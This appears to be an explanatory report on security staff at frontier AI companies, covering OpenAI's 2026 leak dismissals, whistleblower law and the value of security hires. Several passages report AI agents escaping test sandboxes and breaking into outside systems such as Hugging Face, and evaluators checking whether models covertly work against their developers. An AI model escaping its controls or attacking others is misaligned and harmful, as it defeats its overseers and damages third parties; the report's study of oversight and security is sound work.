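Several facts are evidence against retaliation. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed the July letter calling for a slowdown, so signing it was clearly not enough to get someone fired. Investigators also questioned other people, and no report says that OpenAI fired them. Balesni had taken his proposal to a director and an executive, apparently without trouble.

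However, OpenAI has not publicly given an example of what any of the three did wrong, and the reasons it gave them in person are inconsistent. The investigation probably found rule violations, since even Korbak accepts that he used Signal for work. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct.

### How the case compares with Aschenbrenner's

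Leopold Aschenbrenner also lost his job at OpenAI after a leak investigation, and the two cases have more in common than the accusation.

| | Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Balesni, Korbak and Wang, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside researchers | He sent three of them a document for comments | Balesni and Korbak dealt with METR or Greenblatt, by their account with permission or as part of the job. Wang heard no complaint of this kind, by her account |
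| Alleged leak | One document, which he agrees he sent but says was harmless | OpenAI has named no leaked item, and all three deny leaking |
| Earlier criticism | A memo to directors about weak security, which earned him a formal warning | They pressed for readable reasoning, more access for METR or slower development. No earlier warning is known |
| Explanation | OpenAI pointed to a line in the document and, he says, to his earlier warning | Spoken only, they say, and with few details |

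In both cases the company may have punished people for something other than what it was looking for. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found his document only when it searched his records. In 2026 investigators were looking for the source of a news story, but the three say the offences they heard about were talking to outsiders, deleting messages and reading an inbox. A thorough search of almost anyone who works with outside researchers would probably turn up some breach of the rules, so whoever chooses the suspects has a great deal of power, even if every breach is real. Investigators may still have acted in good faith, because employees who talk to outsiders are natural suspects when a secret gets out.

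Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely, while the other three critics wanted independent experts to see more of its work. OpenAI therefore can't have been punishing a single set of opinions. It might have disliked criticism of any kind, or it might have enforced its confidentiality rules regardless of opinion.

The clearest difference is how specific the explanations were. Aschenbrenner could publicly dispute whether a line on planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 was confidential, but OpenAI gave the three nothing that specific to dispute. It may have had good reasons to say less, since describing a leaked model design in a dismissal letter would put the secret in another document. But it could have told them which conversation or message it objected to without describing the design.

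### Power over people and power over schedules

OpenAI dismissed the three a month after The Information's story, but it acted on its employees' emails about poor monitoring only after months and a public break-in. So OpenAI seems to act faster on a suspected leaker than on a badly monitored test.

Much of the difference comes from how long each measure delays the company's work. Losing three employees is painful but delays few projects, whereas a two-week training pause holds up an entire generation of models. Research and product leaders also gain from strict secrecy, because OpenAI loses part of its lead if a rival learns how Astra works. They gain less from slower tests, which make it harder to compete, because much of the damage falls on outsiders when an agent breaks into another company.

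This contrast has limits. Secrecy also slows research, because compartments stop colleagues from sharing useful results, and OpenAI accepted that slowdown in 2025. OpenAI also stopped valuable training in August and September 2026, though apparently on executives' orders.

Security investigators have the authority to search and question colleagues, but they may only be able to recommend punishment, not decide it. If an investigator recommended dismissing a valued employee and a research director objected, the director might win. No public case shows an investigator being overruled on a dismissal, but such a case would be unlikely to become public.

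The leak investigators also have different jobs from the engineers who protect research systems, and one group's power doesn't necessarily help the other. For example, the investigators could probably discover that the head of research had emailed a competitor, but they couldn't make him disconnect a research cluster that an engineer wanted offline.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a broader version of this argument in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that the company assured the public that its experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it missed signs that agents had escaped. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI disputes the lawsuit's account, and no court has tested the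 allegations. If they are true, OpenAI monitored its agents far less closely than its staff could have expected it to monitor a suspected leaker.

### Does hunting for leaks discourage useful reports?

Security teams depend on colleagues to report problems, including their own mistakes. An engineer who has pasted a password into the wrong channel can limit the damage by saying so within the hour. If she thinks she might lose her job over it, she may delete the message and hope nobody saw it.

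Wang says she reported her own mistake at once, and that OpenAI fired her over the same inbox. Even if OpenAI had evidence that would justify the dismissal, her former colleagues have heard her version in detail and only general statements from the company. The next person who opens the wrong email might reasonably decide not to report it.

The three also say their dismissals have made people afraid to talk to auditors. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that employees won't tell auditors what is really going on. In their letter, the three blamed unclear rules as well as fear, since they had believed they were acting within the company's norms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to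 protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

The evidence for this chilling effect is still thin. It is mostly what three dismissed employees say they have heard from friends, and the three have an obvious interest in the claim. OpenAI says that its staff debate safety every day, often very critically, and that it will remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. But such fear is hard to measure, because people who are afraid to report a problem are also unlikely to tell a journalist.

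The best argument for letting security teams investigate their colleagues is that a company can't protect its secrets if nobody is punished for leaking them. Someone selling a model design to a rival may use the same encrypted app as a careful safety researcher, so investigators have to question both. If a company never investigated outspoken employees, thieves could also avoid scrutiny by speaking out.

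Secrecy can even serve safety. The three wanted to stop the industry from adopting designs that hide a model's reasoning. A story reporting that such a technique had made Astra more powerful may encourage other companies to try it, which is close to the race Pachocki feared. But if the design stayed secret, outsiders could hardly object to it.

Both sides could accept clearer rules. Korbak wants companies to spell out how employees may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. Employees there can at least find out in advance that they may not describe a model's design to an evaluator.

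Companies could also separate honest mistakes from deliberate leaks more visibly. American pilots who break a rule by accident can report it to a confidential system that NASA runs, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules. The FAA generally waives the penalty if the pilot reports within ten days, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. An AI company could likewise have one team receive reports of mistakes and another investigate leaks, and promise not to punish people for accidents they report promptly. This promise would have covered Wang's email, if her account is accurate, but it wouldn't have settled the argument over Korbak's Signal messages.

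## What protects an employee who objects?

A security engineer in California now has fairly strong legal protection if she tells her manager or the state's attorney general that her company is breaking its published rules on model weights, but almost none if she tells an outside researcher. Most of this protection comes from a law that took effect in January 2026. Before then, what she could safely say depended more on her employer's contracts than on any statute.

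### The agreements OpenAI asked leavers to sign

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. The law gave Kokotajlo little to rely on, and he owed this outcome to press coverage.

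OpenAI's former employees must still keep its confidential information secret, as they would at almost any technology company, so security staff gain less from the change than others do. A policy researcher can criticise OpenAI's priorities without revealing much, but a security engineer has to describe a confidential flaw to be believed.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that their confidentiality agreements were so broad that they could not speak up. Whistleblower law didn't help much either, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to:

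- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff voice such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

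The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid anyone, including private companies, from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

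### Who may report what, and to whom

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or fix the problem |
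| California's general whistleblower law | All employees, but not contractors | A breach of any law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor, or a public body after trying to tell the employer |
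| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and their relatives | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |

It is unclear whether security staff belong in the first row. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't list job titles. Its definition of a critical safety incident is broader for whistleblowers than for companies' own reports. For whistleblowers, it includes theft of model weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property", as well as theft that leads to injury. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, suggests that under this definition the law could protect anyone with some responsibility for information security. On a narrower reading, it might protect only a company's safety team. LawAI expects that a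 court may have to decide.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, because legislators took them out of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If a company hires a consultant to break into its systems, and he loses the contract after reporting that half the staff can copy the model weights, neither California law clearly helps him. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that he is really an employee.

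LawAI also criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. California's general law does cover them, according to a summary by the law firm Tofigh Law. So if an engineer reported a breach of the law, her husband at the same company would be protected, but perhaps not if she reported only a danger.

New York almost had a whistleblower rule specifically for AI companies. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amended act of March 2026 dropped the whole section. The text published by the New York State Senate gives individuals no right to sue under the act but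 leaves their rights under other laws intact.

The other law that matters most is Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which in some ways protects employees better than SB 53. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person is enough, so an employee doesn't have to show that more than 50 people could die. Section 740 also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public. A responder in New York who refused to restart a dangerous test might therefore have some legal backing. She wouldn't have stop authority, because her colleagues could still restart the test without her.

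The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks, so weak protection of weights can be a breach that security staff could report. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But each member state enforces the directive through its own employment law. An engineer in Paris or Dublin could use it, while one in San Francisco could send a report to the EU but would struggle to use European law to get her job back.

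### A memo to the board

Suppose a security engineer at a large California AI company finds that 40 people who don't need the model weights can copy them. Her managers do nothing, so she writes to the board.

She could argue that the company is creating a catastrophic danger, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act covers the "storage" of a model as well as its use, which helps her. But the harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If criminals stole the model and directed its attacks on hospitals themselves, LawAI's reading suggests the danger wouldn't count, no matter how many people died.

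She would do better to argue that the company is breaking its own rules. SB 53 requires the company to follow a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders. If the framework limits access to people who need it for their work, the 40 accounts look like a breach of the law, and she doesn't have to estimate how many people could die if the weights were stolen. California's general law also protects any employee who reports the breach to the right person, whether or not she counts as a covered employee under SB 53.

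The weakness of this argument is that the company writes the rules. A vague framework is hard to violate, and the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, Anthropic left insiders with standing access to the model weights out of its security standard, so an engineer worried about such colleagues would then have had less to cite.

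Her protection also depends on whom she writes to. The CISO clearly has authority over her, so a memo to him is safe. The board as a whole has authority over everyone, but a single director can't normally give her orders, and a company could argue that the law doesn't cover writing to one or two directors. SB 53 offers a more certain route. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If she accuses an officer of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with him. It must also update her every month on what it is doing about her report. However, a quarter is a long time to leave 40 accounts open. The act also doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try to identify who wrote a report, and LawAI points out that they could often work it out.

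Under SB 53, a covered employee who is fired after making a report has to show only that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. This test would make a big difference in a case like Leopold Aschenbrenner's. By his account, OpenAI told him that his security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. If he had shown that a superalignment researcher was a covered employee and that his memo described a kind of danger the law covers, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have fired him for the leaked document alone.

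She can also ask a judge for an order protecting her job while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence. The company could still dismiss her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, it may have to pay her legal fees. The damages she could win are a greater risk to the company than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or about a week's pay in the head of preparedness job that OpenAI advertised in 2025.

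Retaliation is harder for security staff to prove because they report weaknesses every day. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide to the general law, explains that since 2014 a report has counted as whistleblowing even when making it is part of the employee's job. But an engineer who files 50 reports a year will have filed one shortly before she is fired, so the timing is much weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be for a researcher who wrote a single memo.

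The law protects the employee's job but does not require anyone to act on her report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic danger if nobody has broken the law. But if the company has violated its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

### A message to an outside researcher

Suppose the same engineer sends the same facts to a researcher at a nonprofit, hoping the researcher will press the company to close the accounts.

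Neither California law lists outside researchers as recipients, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. California's general law doesn't shield an employee who reveals trade secrets, and a description of where a company keeps its weights and how to reach them could well be a trade secret. The company could fire her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and perhaps sue her. New York's law protects reports to supervisors and public bodies, so it wouldn't help either. Even the right-to-warn signatories wanted protection for publishing confidential information only after other channels had failed.

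A security weakness becomes more dangerous as more people learn about it, and a researcher's laptop is probably easier to break into than the attorney general's office. A researcher who objects has better options, including the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Federal trade secret law also lets people confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

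The October 2026 dismissals were harder to classify because, by the researchers' account, OpenAI had approved some of their contact with outsiders. But an employer's permission is not a legal right, and the company can later dispute how much it had permitted.

### The bill in Congress

A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover security staff much more directly. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability". According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), this generally means a failure or lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal, hack or otherwise acquire AI technology. The engineer with the 40 accounts wouldn't have to mention casualties or her company's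 framework to be protected. She could also report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if nobody had broken a law.

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill would allow six years to bring a claim but offer no financial reward.

Another proposal, a House package, could weaken existing protection. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package would override, for at least three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of one of its authors said the package would move frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. If the override included SB 53's whistleblower sections and Congress hadn't passed Grassley's bill, security staff would probably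 have to rely on the states' general laws again.

### Attaullah Baig's case against Meta

Meta dismissed Attaullah Baig, the head of security at its subsidiary WhatsApp, in February 2025. He sued that September, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace. He said he had warned senior executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, and that his managers had retaliated against him.

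Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance and calls his claims distorted. The US Department of Labor had rejected his earlier retaliation complaint.

Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law that protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Bad security alone wasn't enough, so he had to argue that Meta had misled investors about its data protection. The court threw out some of his earlier theories. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta asked the court in October 2026 to dismiss the case permanently, arguing that the fourth version of his complaint still didn't show that the managers who allegedly retaliated had known about his reports.

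On 27 November 2026 the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face Baig's retaliation claim. The judge found it plausible that they had known about or suspected his reports, according to *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* (Eslinger, 2026). The ruling doesn't establish that Baig's allegations are true, and it took him more than 14 months to win the chance to prove them.

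Unlike Aschenbrenner and the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, Baig held a senior security job, and he accused Meta of allowing the kind of excessive access that a security engineer at an AI lab might find. His case is still an imperfect comparison, because WhatsApp's data controls have little to do with training frontier models. Sarbanes-Oxley may become more useful at OpenAI and Anthropic if they go ahead with their planned listings. A security engineer there could then report that the company had told shareholders its weights were well protected when they weren't.

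Meta's argument about what the managers knew also shows a problem with anonymous channels. Anonymity makes it harder to punish the author of a report, but if the company fires her anyway, she has to show that someone had guessed she wrote it. Signing the report increases her risk of retaliation but strengthens any lawsuit she brings over it.

### Embedded evaluators

An employee might also be able to speak to an outsider invited by the company. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed in October and includes a list of subjects that staff must not disclose.

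OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers and testing whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
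- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are substantial investigations of how models behave, and OpenAI allowed them voluntarily. But none of the evaluators is assessing how well the company protects its weights or whether too many employees have access to them, so an engineer with either complaint would be raising it with people who were there to examine something else.

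The evaluator Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable.

A rule like this is sensible, since employees can be wrong or repeat rumours. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a claim, OpenAI learns that somebody made it, and if only three people could have known the fact, investigators may question all three. A careful evaluator would treat the employee's remark as a tip and look for evidence in the records, so she is safest when her complaint concerns something the evaluator can already access. According to LawAI, SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation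 either, so one that annoyed the company could lose its access.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to Slack, can talk only to certain people, and have not been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called METR's task "extremely narrow", though he thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. METR had also wanted to examine internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example.

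The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also think the company has retreated from Altman's pledge to give outside auditors employee-like access, and that the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary given the pledge, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI says it developed the rules with the assessors' input, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independence. A security team would have a legitimate concern about giving outsiders unrestricted access to the company's Slack, especially after a break-in by its own agents and an alleged bugging.

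### The White House accord

OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

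An auditor who examined internal controls could help security staff more than the four evaluators can, because the auditor might check who can copy the weights. An engineer who had failed to persuade the head of research could show the auditor the same evidence, and the board committee might then see it in a report that no manager had written. But OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees concerned with safety, and Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI could still overrule theirs. The terms reported so far include no protection for employees who talk to the auditor.

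SB 53 may make the accord slightly stronger than it looks. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knowingly and falsely announced that it had put the accord's controls in place for such risks could be breaking California law. An employee who reported this to the attorney general would have legal protection, though the accord itself gives her none.

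## What difference can one security hire make?

Whether a security job is worth taking depends largely on the candidate's leverage, meaning the difference she would make compared with what would happen if she didn't take it. Suppose she persuades a company to disconnect a research cluster from the internet in her first month. If the next candidate on the list would have done the same, her leverage over that cluster is zero, however good her work was. If the job would have stayed empty for six months, her leverage is the extra six months that the cluster spends offline.

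### Scarce skills and refused requests

One security hire makes more difference when few other people could do the job. *AI security*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, reports that people with both security skills and AI expertise are fairly rare even inside frontier companies. 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, thinks a security professional can learn the necessary AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security. Security experts were already hard to hire in 2019, when *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (global catastrophic risk reduction) described how a funder and some of its grantees had struggled to hire ones who didn't already care about such risks. But small nonprofits have more trouble hiring than companies that pay as well as OpenAI.

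The shortage also matters less as a team grows. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, said in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024) that the team had two people when he joined and had since grown to 30. The third person on a team like that can decide what it builds first, while the hundredth mostly adds to what others have started.

Some people argue that with so many applicants, it makes no difference who takes the job. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) replies that the person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. The reply is reasonable, but interviews mostly test technical skill. Two engineers with the same score may differ greatly in their willingness to tell a head of research that his test environment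 isn't safe, and a candidate's influence may come mainly from that willingness.

A security hire makes less difference when the company refuses their requests. If the head of research turns down every request to cut the cluster's connection, the cluster stays open whether the engineer is excellent or mediocre. A hire therefore makes the most difference in a job that few people could do, at a company that acts on a reasonable share of their recommendations.

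### What each role can change without permission

| Role | What they can change alone | What needs someone else's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers who build controls | The design and default settings of systems they own | Anything that changes how researchers work |
| Responders | Which alerts they pursue, and how they describe the danger to colleagues | In most cases, halting an experiment |
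| Investigators | Whose records they examine | Punishments, and any change to research systems |
| Leaders | The team's priorities, and which problems executives hear about | Delays, budgets and engineers from other departments |

Engineers who build controls probably have the most consistent influence, because other engineers adopt a good default without having to be persuaded. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates hosted outside the company's own website, describes a team that maintains shared security software so that other engineers avoid whole classes of flaws without becoming experts. The team aims to "make the secure thing easy and the easy thing secure". Anthropic's engineers also automated security reviews of new projects with a tool that compares design documents with known methods of attack, which saved most of the reviewing team's time. An engineer who builds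 such a tool can affect every project that uses it, but the tool also makes engineers who do the reviews by hand easier to replace.

The same guide says infrastructure security should never be "a blocker" for new computing environments. This may only mean that security engineers should start early enough that nobody has to wait for them, but it also suggests that engineers don't earn praise for refusing to open an unsafe cluster.

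Some controls need one difficult decision and little cooperation afterwards. Ladish described one such control, a physical limit on how much data can leave a data centre, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model's weights take up one terabyte and the cable out of the data centre carries one megabyte a second. Copying the weights out would take about 11 and a half days, which would give responders time to notice. But 100 megabytes of source code would leave in under two minutes. Ladish thinks source code is probably more important to protect, because a thief could use it to train a more powerful model.

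He also found that he couldn't tell how well his controls worked. An engineer who keeps servers running can see how often they fail, but a security engineer may never learn how much difference her work made.

One decision by a security responder can make a large difference. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff, without being overruled, decided to let a hacking test continue. Someone else on call might have decided differently, and that could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nova DasSarma, then responsible for Anthropic's security, was already worried about weak sandboxes across the industry and about new models "running arbitrary code with access to the network". A responder with that worry might have read the June alert as an escape rather than a successful test. But DasSarma's concern didn't prevent failures at Anthropic, which disclosed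 in 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet.

An investigator can prevent a serious loss by catching one thief. If there is no thief, she may do harm by making honest colleagues afraid to report mistakes. Few investigators seem to have described the job publicly, so candidates will find it harder to judge than the engineering roles.

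Security leaders influence what everyone else in security does. Jason Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first CISO and is now deputy CISO. According to his speaker profile at the software company Databricks, he helps shape strategy for incident response, compliance, physical security, engineering and IT. Someone in his position can decide that a team will spend a year isolating research clusters rather than hardening laptops. But executives still have to agree to the delays such a project requires, so a leader's influence depends more on who runs the company than an engineer's does.

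### The value of a year's proposals

Suppose an engineer makes 20 proposals in a year (all figures here are invented). Sixteen of them, such as shortening the life of login credentials, would take little effort. Each would reduce risk by 1 unit, and the company adopts 60% of them. The other four, such as holding back a model until its test cluster is offline, would delay a release. Each would reduce risk by 10 units, but the company adopts only 10% of them.

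The cheap proposals produce 16 × 1 × 0.6 = 9.6 units and the delays produce 4 × 10 × 0.1 = 4, for an average of 13.6 a year. In about two years out of three, she would win none of her delays and finish with about 9.6.

After a serious incident, the company might adopt 60% of the delays as well. Those four proposals, which had added little before, would then be worth 24, raising the total to 33.6 and making up nearly three-quarters of it. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack suggest that adoption can jump like this, but the size of the jump here is a guess.

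| Assumption | Cheap proposals | Delays | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary year | 9.6 | 4 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary year, but asking for delays annoys colleagues, who then adopt only 40% of the cheap proposals | 6.4 | 4 | 10.4 |
| After an incident | 9.6 | 24 | 33.6 |
| After an incident, but only one of the four delays addresses what went wrong | 9.6 | 9 | 18.6 |

The second row shows why many security staff stop asking for delays. If the requests lose her that much goodwill, they add only 0.8 to the 9.6 she would have achieved without them. The last row shows the risk of relying on an incident. Companies tend to fix the weakness that has just embarrassed them, so an escape by AI agents may do nothing to advance a plan for guarding against insiders.

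These totals don't measure her leverage, because executives would also be more willing to listen to another engineer after an incident. She can make a difference by preparing measures before an incident. Suppose the next candidate would start designing the four measures only after the incident and would finish two before executives lost interest. He would achieve 9.6 + 12 = 21.6. If she had all four ready, she would achieve 12 more.

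If preparing the designs meant giving up four easy proposals, she would lose 2.4 units in the year. Preparing them would be worthwhile if the chance of a suitable incident that year were above one in five, and a lower chance would be enough if the designs stayed useful for several years. For a research cluster, being ready might mean having a tested local copy of the software that researchers download, a realistic estimate of the delay, and a way to reverse the change if it breaks something.

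The adoption rates matter more than the arithmetic. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay about a small group of worried staff at a careless AI company, argues that they can keep only measures that use little computing power and don't make anyone else's work harder, because colleagues will get the rest rolled back. One commenter replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" of that kind, but later allowed that monitoring a company's internal use of its models after the fact might be an exception. If that is right, a 60% adoption rate is too optimistic. At 30%, the total in an ordinary year falls to 8.8, and the rare successful delay accounts for almost half of it.

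A delay is also worth more before an incident than after it, because it might prevent the damage. The sum counts the two equally, so it overstates the value of an engineer who waits for a crisis. She should make her requests before an incident, even if she expects a refusal, and keep the written reply.

The essay argues that a few careful people matter most where hardly anyone else is careful. This suggests that one more safety-minded employee adds less at Anthropic, which already has many. 80,000 Hours, however, recommends favouring companies that acknowledge the risks. Suppose a careless company adopts 30% of the easy changes an engineer proposes and 5% of the delays, for a total of 6.8. If the next candidate would have proposed none of them, her leverage is the full 6.8. At a careful company she might achieve 13.6, but if the next candidate would have achieved 11, her leverage is only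 2.6. She has more leverage at the careless company only as long as it tolerates her, and it would probably be a less pleasant place to work.

### The case for joining

The main argument for taking one of these jobs is that security helps even if the company is doing harm overall. 80,000 Hours warns that most jobs at frontier AI companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, but it guesses that "securing powerful systems" is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is. A thief has no reason to keep a model's safeguards. Companies also bear only part of the harm from a theft, so they tend to spend too little on preventing one, and a good hire can make up a little of the shortfall.

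A second argument, from Holden Karnofsky in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, is that demand for security staff far exceeds supply. In response to people who worry that better security would only give false comfort, he says that if a large number of excellent security people all said a system wasn't safe, everyone would probably feel less secure than they do now. He also thinks imperfect security is worth having, because even a government's hackers make mistakes, and several failed attempts could delay them by months. Karnofsky admits he is no security expert. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and cofounded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so readers should judge his arguments on their merits. His point about failed attempts is convincing, but his reply about false comfort is weaker, because a company can feel less secure and carry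 on anyway.

### The case against, and the replies

A respected security expert lends a company credibility by working there. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher known for his scepticism about AI hacking, wrote to colleagues in March 2026, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves About AI Safety*. Anthropic announced in April that it was delaying the release, though there is no public evidence that his note was the reason. In June, after the White House restricted a public version with added safeguards, Anthropic sent Carlini to Washington as part of a team arguing for that version's release.

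He may have been right both times, because the public version had protections that the original lacked. But officials probably listened more closely because he was known to have raised the alarm. An employee can limit this effect by explaining publicly what she does and doesn't endorse. Before Joe Carlsmith started work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he didn't endorse everything the company had done and was probably more worried than its typical employee about AI escaping human control. Security staff can do less of this, because specific criticism of a company's defences would help attackers.

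Good security could also speed up risky work. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had tied its commercial success to its safety measures. An engineer who helped the company meet a required security standard therefore also helped it launch. Whether that made the world safer depends on what the company would have done without her. She sped up the launch if the company would have waited, but made it safer if the company would have weakened the standard and launched anyway.

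Anthropic's recent history suggests that it is more likely to weaken its security standard than to wait until it meets it. The company narrowed the standard eight days before it first had to meet it, and has since dropped its general promise to pause. If a company rarely waits, a security engineer has less reason to worry that her work speeds it up and more reason to worry that it will ignore her. Carlsmith disagrees with people who think Anthropic does more harm than good, but he also thinks that someone can do good work at a harmful institution, so the effect of the particular job matters more than the company's overall record.

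The job can also change after someone accepts it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who had applied for work on reducing catastrophic risk. Matt Knight, OpenAI's former head of security, became its vice president of security products, according to Fordham University's *The Year of AI*. Products that find software flaws can protect many people, so his move wasn't necessarily a loss to the public, but time spent on products can't go toward securing the company's own clusters.

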